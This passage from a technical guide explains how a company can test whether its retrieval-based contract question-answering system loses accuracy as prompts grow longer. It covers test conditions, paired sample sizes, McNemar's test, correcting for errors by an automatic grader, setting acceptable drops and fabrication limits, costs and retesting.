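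Padding can be realistic, though. For the liability question, the company could add other sections of the same contract, or the chunks its own search ranks just below the current cut-off. The added text would then include the insurance clause and the cap on the customer's liability, as a longer real prompt would. The test would no longer isolate the effect of the number of tokens, but the company mainly needs to know what happens when its own prompts grow.

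The test has to be somewhat artificial because it must give the reader the same question at several lengths, which real users rarely do. Qin and colleagues studied naturally occurring documents, so they could report only associations. They suggest that future studies vary the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed, which is the design criticized here as artificial.

### Would a more detailed end-to-end test be enough?

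An end-to-end test under realistic conditions already includes any harm from length, but a single average may hide it. A compromise is to keep the end-to-end test and report accuracy separately for short and long prompts, and for local and scattered evidence. Qin and colleagues recommend something similar for benchmarks. They found that length does more harm when evidence is scattered, which is a good reason to split the results both ways.

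This is enough for many companies, under two conditions. The first is that the test includes enough long cases. If the company picks 200 questions at random and 10% are long, it gets 20 long ones, and a score of 60% on those has a margin of error of about 21 points. Only a few of the 20 may have scattered evidence. The company can include more long questions by choosing 100 long and 100 short ones, then weighting the long ones at 10% and the short ones at 90% in the overall score.

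The configuration also has to stay the same, because the results apply to one reader, one value of k, one way of chunking and one range of conversation lengths. If the company plans to change any of these within a few months, it will have to repeat the test or extrapolate.

Even a detailed breakdown may not identify the cause of a low score. These two invented systems both answer 60% of long questions correctly:

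| | Weak search | Weak reader |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with all evidence in the prompt | 62% | 95% |
| Correct when all evidence is there | 94% | 63% |
| Correct when some is missing | 5% | 5% |
| Long questions answered correctly | 60% | 60% |

Raising k would probably help the system with the weak search and could make the other one worse.

The company can tell these systems apart by recording, for each question, whether all the marked evidence reached the prompt. Muthyam kept a similar record, but ready-made evaluation tools may not provide one. *The RAT* (2026) criticizes existing frameworks for scoring each quality separately and ignoring how the reader's results depend on the retriever's. The company can't tell from a retrieval score of 80% and an answer score of 75% whether the wrong answers came from the questions where the search failed.

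Even when the reader has all the evidence, a drop from 92% accuracy on short cases to 63% on long ones would be ambiguous. The length itself may cause the drop, but longer contracts may also have more complicated liability terms, and questions about them may be harder at any length. Shorter prompts would help if the extra text is causing the errors, but not if the reader can't work out how an exception applies to a cap.

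Only a comparison that keeps the question and evidence fixed can settle this, so a separate length test is worth its cost here. The company can run it on just the long questions, using the evidence it has already marked. If the reader also gets 63% right when given only that evidence, the company should look for a better reader or send those questions to a lawyer. If accuracy rises to 90%, shortening the prompt is the better fix.

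The company can skip the comparison if it would do the same thing in either case. For example, a firm that sends every question about a large contract to a lawyer needs to know that the long cases fail, but not why.

### Do laws or standards require it?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for a test of accuracy against context length. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their life, and providers must state accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use. These duties start on December 2, 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, after a delay described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law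 Review, July 2026). An internal tool for questions about supplier contracts probably isn't high-risk. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends measuring performance under conditions similar to those of actual use. That is a good reason to test a system with long prompts if it will receive them, but the organisation can choose the method.

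## How should the test be built, and what result is good enough?

The test lengths should come from the pipeline's own logs. For each call, the company records how many tokens the reader received after packing, which most model providers return with the answer. Before launch, the company can get these counts by running a few hundred draft questions, including some long conversations, through the finished pipeline.

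Suppose the median prompt has 5,000 tokens, the 95th percentile is 20,000 and the longest is 61,000. A test that stopped at 20,000 tokens would leave out 5% of prompts, or 500 a year if staff ask 10,000 questions. Testing at 5,000, 20,000 and 60,000 tokens covers almost everything the system sends. The company should also note what made the long prompts long, such as section expansion or old conversation turns, because the test prompts should contain the same kind of text.

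A trial with 20 questions is worth running before paying a lawyer to write hundreds. In a talk published as hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), Kelly Hong of Chroma advises developers to run a few examples with a short, focused context and again with a long, padded one, then compare the answers. Twenty questions can't measure a 5-point drop, but they would reveal a collapse like GLM 4.6's at 200,000 tokens. Reading the answers the model got wrong also helps the team decide what to ask in the full test.

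### Writing the questions

Each question needs a reference answer and the start and end positions of the supporting evidence in the contract. Using positions is safer than searching for the answer's wording. Muthyam counted a search as successful only if it found the right paragraph, because short answers such as "5,000" appear in many unrelated chunks. In a contract, "twelve months" would also appear in unrelated chunks.

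A full set might look like this:

| Group | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | How many days' notice must the supplier give? | 100 |
| Several passages, close together | What interest applies to a late invoice, if the next clause defines "late"? | 100 |
| Several passages, far apart | How much could the supplier owe for a data leak? | 200 |
| Unanswerable | Which court hears disputes, if the contract names none? | 150 |

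The dispersion formula can separate the second group from the third. The test has the most questions on scattered evidence because Qin and colleagues found that greater length was associated with larger performance losses on such questions. If these questions are less common in real use than in the test, the company should weight each group by its share of real questions when it reports an overall score.

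Someone who didn't write the question should then try to answer it from the marked passages alone, which catches missing definitions and exceptions. Qin and colleagues automated this step for most of their sources. They had a model answer each question three times from the evidence and kept the question only if all three answers were right.

A different model or a person should do this check, and the reader being tested should then answer the evidence-only prompts afresh to set the baseline. Reusing the reader's answers from the check would inflate the baseline. Suppose the reader has a 90% chance of answering each of 400 questions correctly from the evidence. If the company keeps only the 360 or so questions the reader got right and counts those same answers, the baseline is 100% by construction. Running the same prompts again would give about 90%, an apparent 10-point drop with no added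 text.

Unanswerable questions take a lot of work to write because someone has to confirm that the contract really contains no answer. It takes less work to delete a clause from a copy of the contract, along with any references that reveal what it said. Deletion can also change the correct answer instead of removing it. Without the sentence in Schedule 7, the correct answer to the liability question becomes twelve months' fees. A reader that gives the same answer with and without that sentence isn't using the sentence.

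### The six conditions

The reader answers the same questions in six conditions:

| Condition | What the reader receives besides the question |
|---|---|
| No context | Nothing |
| Evidence only | The marked passages |
| Unrelated padding | The evidence, surrounded by text on other subjects |
| Hard negatives | The evidence, surrounded by the passages the company's own search ranks highest |
| Real pipeline | Whatever the pipeline sends |
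| Whole document | The full contract |

The team runs the two padded conditions at all three lengths. Ordinary prose makes better padding than blank space, which can lower accuracy by itself. For the hard negatives, the team takes the search results for the question, removes the evidence and adds the rest in rank order until the prompt reaches the target length. The team should check the top few results for a second correct answer or another exception. At each length, the evidence should be at the same positions in both conditions, so only the surrounding text differs.

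The no-context condition matters because a reader may answer correctly without using the documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) ran this control on a small version of Llama 3.1 with questions about well-known facts. The table shows the results of 147 runs in each condition.

| What the reader received | Correct (%) | Declined to answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Retrieved passages | 77.6 | 12.2 |
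| Three true but off-topic passages | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The reader scored 83.7% with no passages and 77.6% with retrieved ones. The gap could easily be chance, because the runs covered just 37 distinct questions. The instructions also differed, since the reader had to rely on its own knowledge in the first condition and only on the passages in the other two. The no-passage score is still useful, because someone who saw only the 77.6% might have credited retrieval with answers the reader already knew.

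A reader can guess some terms of a private contract. Twelve months' fees is a common liability cap, so a reader may name it without seeing clause 12. In the no-context condition, the company should ask for a best guess, since a reader told to use only the documents would probably decline every time, as Fasolino's did with off-topic passages. The result is good for flagging questions to rewrite or drop, but it is a poor baseline for measuring what retrieval adds because the instructions differ from those used with retrieval.

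The other comparisons help to isolate particular faults:

| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Correct with no context | The question doesn't need the contract |
| Wrong with evidence only | The reader can't do the reasoning, or the marks or reference answer are wrong |
| Drop from evidence only to unrelated padding | The reader is sensitive to length |
| Further drop with hard negatives at the same length | Similar passages mislead the reader |
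| Further drop in the real pipeline | Evidence is missing, or the passages are badly ordered or labelled |
| Pipeline worse than whole document | Retrieval is the wrong route for these questions, or needs repair |

The evidence-only score can be too high because guessing is easier when the prompt contains nothing else. Comparing scores at 5,000 and 60,000 tokens of padding largely avoids this problem, since both prompts contain other possible answers.

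Here are some invented results for the 400 answerable questions:

| Condition | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| No context | 6 |
| Evidence only | 93 |
| Unrelated padding, at 5,000 / 20,000 / 60,000 tokens | 93 / 92 / 91 |
| Hard negatives, at the same lengths | 91 / 85 / 79 |
| Real pipeline, averaging 7,000 tokens | 74 |
| Whole contract | 78 |

Length alone costs this reader 2 points at most, and hard negatives cost it 7 points at 20,000 tokens.

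The pipeline's 74% accuracy has a different cause. Suppose the logs show that all the evidence reached the prompt for 320 of the 400 questions, and that the reader correctly answered 291 of those and 4 of the other 80. Missing evidence then accounts for 76 of the 105 wrong answers.

Raising k might recover some of that evidence, but if prompts grow to 20,000 tokens, the reader's accuracy when it has the evidence falls to about 85%. Based on the split between questions with and without their evidence, the larger k improves overall accuracy only if retrieval returns all the evidence for more than 86% of questions, up from 80%.

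### How many questions are enough?

A good test depends heavily on pairing, which means giving the reader the same questions with short and long prompts and comparing the results question by question. This keeps question difficulty the same on both sides. If the short and long prompts used different questions, the company couldn't tell whether a gap came from prompt length or from one set of questions being harder.

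In a paired test, only the questions whose result changes affect the measured drop. Let ℓ be the share lost, meaning right in the short prompt and wrong in the long one, and g the share gained, meaning the reverse. The drop is d = ℓ − g. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ℓ + g − d²) / d²

questions. This is a special case of a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for comparing two models. If the reader loses 8% and gains 3%,

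n = 7.85 × (0.11 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 340.

An unpaired test of 85% against 80% needs about 900 questions in each group:

n = 7.85 × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.0025 ≈ 900.

Pairing therefore cuts the number of questions somebody has to write from 1,800 to 340. The reduction is smaller if more results change in both directions. If 12% of answers go from right to wrong and 7% go from wrong to right, detecting the same 5-point drop takes about 590 questions. The team can estimate both percentages from a first batch of 50 or 100 questions.

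A set of 200 questions, which would cost about $5,000 in a lawyer's time, can reliably detect a drop of about 6.5 points or more. With 100 questions, the drop has to be about 9 points or more. The 100 one-passage questions in the set above can therefore reveal a large problem with that type of question, but not a small one.

These numbers assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one contract aren't, because an unusual layout could affect all ten. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in a score, on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. A test is therefore more informative if its questions are spread across many contracts, with a few on each.

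The company should also choose its main comparison before seeing any results. Five comparisons in four groups of questions make 20 tests. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked significant. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this and handles grouped questions and sample sizes. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for several models that answered the same questions. The company could use it by treating the six conditions as the models.

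### Repeated runs and evidence position

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. In another of Fasolino's controls, the reader answered 147 identical prompts twice at a low temperature. The wording matched exactly in 88.4% of cases, and only one answer changed between right and wrong. Other readers may vary much more, so the company should run one condition twice. If 12 answers change from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right on identical prompts, a similar number of changes between two lengths is probably noise.

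Asking each question several times reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5 (about 12.9 to 6.8 after correcting a slip in his variance calculation). Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. Three answers per question is a sensible start for the contract test, since a new question costs $25 in a lawyer's time and another answer costs a few cents.

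When each question is answered three times, the team should average the three scores before making comparisons. Treating 400 questions as 1,200 would make the result look far more certain than it is. Extra answers also can't make up for a set of questions that doesn't represent what staff ask.

Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers is a mistake unless the live system also uses the lower setting. Miller points out that it changes the model's behaviour and can even make the score less certain, because questions the model gets right half the time can become ones it always gets right or always gets wrong.

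Fabrication rates are also noisy. Roig ran the same model at the same settings on two servers of the same type and got rates of 24.0% and 21.6%, so a change of one or two percentage points between test dates is weak evidence that a system has become worse.

The team places the evidence for each question at a random position in the prompt and keeps that position the same in both padded conditions. When a question needs several passages, their dispersion should match the original contract. For the liability question, a dispersion of 0.80 puts the two clauses about 15,700 tokens apart in a 20,000-token prompt. To test directly for a position effect, the team can take 100 one-passage questions and put the evidence at the start, middle and end of a 60,000-token prompt. If accuracy varies a lot between positions, reordering the passages is an easy fix to try.

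### Checking the grader

A program can grade answers that are dates or sums of money, but many answers about contracts have to be read to be graded. Teams often use a second language model to compare each of these answers with the reference answer. The second model's grading mistakes can hide a real drop in accuracy or show one that didn't happen.

Two numbers describe such a grader. Sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the grader will report

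p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity).

Suppose true accuracy is 91% at 5,000 tokens and 85% at 20,000, and the grader accepts 95% of right answers at both lengths. At 5,000 tokens, most wrong answers are plain refusals, and it accepts only 10% of them. At 20,000, many are half right, like "twelve months' fees under clause 12", and it accepts 40%. The reported scores are then

5,000 tokens: 0.91 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.10 = 0.874

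20,000 tokens: 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.868

and a 6-point drop looks like 0.6 points.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that two automatic graders ranked a pair of models in the wrong order on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both graders were much worse at marking that model's answers than the other's. Fiedler compared models, so it is an assumption that comparisons between prompt lengths have a similar problem. His graders were also very poor on the biology questions, and a grader given a clear reference answer should do better.

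*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the scores with a sample of answers that people have also marked. Rearranging the formula gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the right error rates for each length, this recovers 91% and 85%. But if the company measures the grader only on short prompts and reuses those rates, it gets 91% and 90%, which hides most of the drop. In Fiedler's biology example, reusing one set of error rates made the result less accurate than the raw scores. The company should check the grader separately in each condition it wants to compare.

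For a set this small, the safest choice is to have people mark every answer in the main comparison. With one answer per question, that is 800 short answers, or about 13 hours of marking at a minute each. The markers shouldn't know which condition an answer came from. The automatic grader can mark the other conditions, and people can check perhaps 50 answers from each, including plenty that the grader marked as incorrect.

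### Is a 6-point drop acceptable?

In the invented results, accuracy with hard negatives falls from 91% at 5,000 tokens to 85% at 20,000. Suppose the reader lost 36 of the 400 questions and gained 12. The drop is 24/400, or 6 points, and its 95% confidence interval is

0.06 ± 1.96 × √[(0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06²) / 400] = 0.06 ± 0.033,

or about 2.7 to 9.3 points.

The company can check whether the drop is real with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that changed:

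z = (36 − 12) / √(36 + 12) ≈ 3.5.

A value that large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tests if length made no difference. For smaller groups, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version of the test over the traditional exact version, which is too cautious. With 7 lost and 1 gained, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.070 and the mid-p version gives 0.039, so only the mid-p result is below the usual 0.05 limit.

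A real drop may still be small enough to accept. Suppose the company decided in advance that it could tolerate a loss of 5 points. Medical researchers testing whether a new treatment is nearly as good as an established one also set the largest acceptable loss beforehand, then compare the whole confidence interval with it, as Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. The company's interval includes a drop of 3 points but also extends past 5, so the test hasn't shown whether the reader meets the company's tolerance.

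Adding questions may not show that the drop is below 5 points. If the true drop is 6 points, no number of questions will show this. If it is 3 points, with 6% of questions lost and 3% gained, the company would need about 1,750 questions for an 80% chance of showing it. Changing the system is probably cheaper than running a test that large.

The opposite mistake is to run a small test, find no significant drop and conclude that the reader is robust. If the reader loses 8 of 100 questions and gains 3, the drop isn't significant, but the confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 11.4. This mistake is common in medicine. A review cited in *Evaluating rural health outcomes* found that 59 of 88 reports claimed two treatments were equivalent because a test had found no significant difference.

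Axelsson also warns that a badly run trial makes treatments look more alike than they are. Similarly, easy questions, harmless padding and a lenient grader all help a weak model pass this test. One safeguard is to run the test on a model already known to do badly on long inputs. If that model's score doesn't drop either, the test is probably too easy.

### Setting the limits

The tolerance should depend on how serious the consequences of an error are. *Superiority and non-inferiority*, another paper on medical trials, recommends asking experts and patients for the smallest difference that matters. For the contract system, the people to ask are lawyers and the staff who act on the answers.

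Suppose section expansion, which produces the 20,000-token prompts, saves staff $10,000 a year in reading time. It affects 1,000 questions a year, and a wrong answer costs $200 on average to put right. The largest drop worth accepting is then

10,000 / (1,000 × 200) = 0.05,

or 5 points. At $1,000 per error, it is 1 point. Showing that a drop is below 1 point would take about 8,600 questions, even if the true drop were zero, with 11% of results changing. For errors that expensive, a lawyer should check the answers, because no affordable test can show that the reader is safe enough.

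The company also needs to set a minimum accuracy, because a reader that is equally bad at every length would pass a limit on the drop alone. In the example, the reader's accuracy of 85% at 20,000 tokens has an interval of about 81.5% to 88.5%, so the reader meets a minimum of 80% but hasn't been shown to meet one of 85%.

Fabrication needs its own limit because an invented clause can do more damage than a missed one, and a good overall score can hide fabrication. If the limit is 5% and the test has 150 unanswerable questions, a reader that fabricates 2 answers passes because the upper end of its 95% interval is 4.7%. A third fabricated answer raises the upper end to 5.7%, so the reader fails even though its measured rate is only 2%. The company should apply this limit at the longest prompt length it allows.

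A reader can pass the fabrication limit by refusing every question. Fasolino's reader fabricated nothing when given off-topic passages, but it answered none of the questions. The company should therefore count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and limit how often the reader refuses questions that the contract answers.

### What to do when the reader fails

The repair depends on which comparison showed the drop.

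If hard negatives are the problem, a smaller k removes some of them but may also remove evidence, so better reranking of a longer list is often safer. Labelling each passage with its contract and section heading may also help. If length alone is the problem, the company can shorten the prompt or have the reader copy out the relevant passages and then answer from them. If evidence is missing, the only fixes are to change the chunking, search or packing, or to fall back to the whole document, as in Self-Route.

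When none of these works well enough, the software can reject any prompt above a fixed length, such as 20,000 tokens, and ask the user to start a new conversation or name a particular contract. This rule doesn't depend on the reader noticing that something is missing. The share of questions it would affect is easy to estimate from the logs, and here it is about 5%.

The software can also send risky questions to a lawyer. Review is worthwhile when

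error rate × share of errors the lawyer catches × cost of an error > cost of review.

If 15% of answers are wrong, a lawyer catches 90% of the errors, and each review costs $25, review is worth the cost for any question where an error would cost more than about $185. That clearly includes a question about unlimited liability, but not one about office opening hours.

After any fix, the company should run the test again, preferably with some questions that nobody looked at while making the change. A prompt tuned on 400 questions may improve results on those questions but not on others.

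### What the test costs

At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, one full pass costs about $500:

| Condition | Input tokens per question | Questions | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 200 | 400 | 0.1 |
| Evidence only | 600 | 400 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated padding, three lengths | 85,000 | 400 | 34.0 |
| Hard negatives, three lengths | 85,000 | 550 | 46.8 |
| Real pipeline | 7,000 | 550 | 3.9 |
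| Whole contract | 150,000 | 550 | 82.5 |
| Total | | | 167.4 |

The 550 questions include the unanswerable ones, which have no evidence, so in the hard-negative condition they get only the other passages. Output adds about $70 if each of the 4,750 answers takes 1,000 tokens, including reasoning, at an assumed $15 per million. Answering every question three times brings the total to around $1,700. A company that would never send whole contracts can leave out the whole-contract condition, which uses nearly half the input tokens.

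Writing the questions costs far more. At 15 minutes each, the 400 answerable ones take 100 hours, or $10,000. The 150 unanswerable ones add about $1,250 if deleting a clause and checking the result takes 5 minutes. A small team could start with 200 answerable questions and three conditions (evidence only, hard negatives and the real pipeline). This smaller test can detect a drop of about 6.5 points and still separate reading failures from retrieval failures.

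### When to test again

The company should repeat the test when any of these things happen:

- The company switches to a new reader model, or the provider updates the current one.
- Someone changes k, the chunk size, the search model, the reranker, the prompt or the reasoning setting.
- The 95th percentile of prompt length rises above 20,000 tokens, or prompts start to exceed 60,000.
- The collection gains a new kind of document, or many near-copies of existing ones.
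- The system starts to keep earlier passages in a conversation or to run repeated searches.

Once the questions are ready, repeating the main comparison costs about $30 in input tokens, plus the time to mark the answers. The model answers each of 400 questions once at 5,000 tokens and once at 20,000, which uses 10 million input tokens. There is little reason to save money by using 50 questions, because a test that small would reliably detect only drops of about 13 points or more.

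The company should keep its original results and compare every new version with them. Axelsson describes how standards can slip in medicine when researchers compare each new treatment only with the one before it. If four successive changes to the contract system each lowered accuracy by 2 points, each could fall within a 5-point tolerance, but accuracy would end up 8 points lower than when the company first approved the system.
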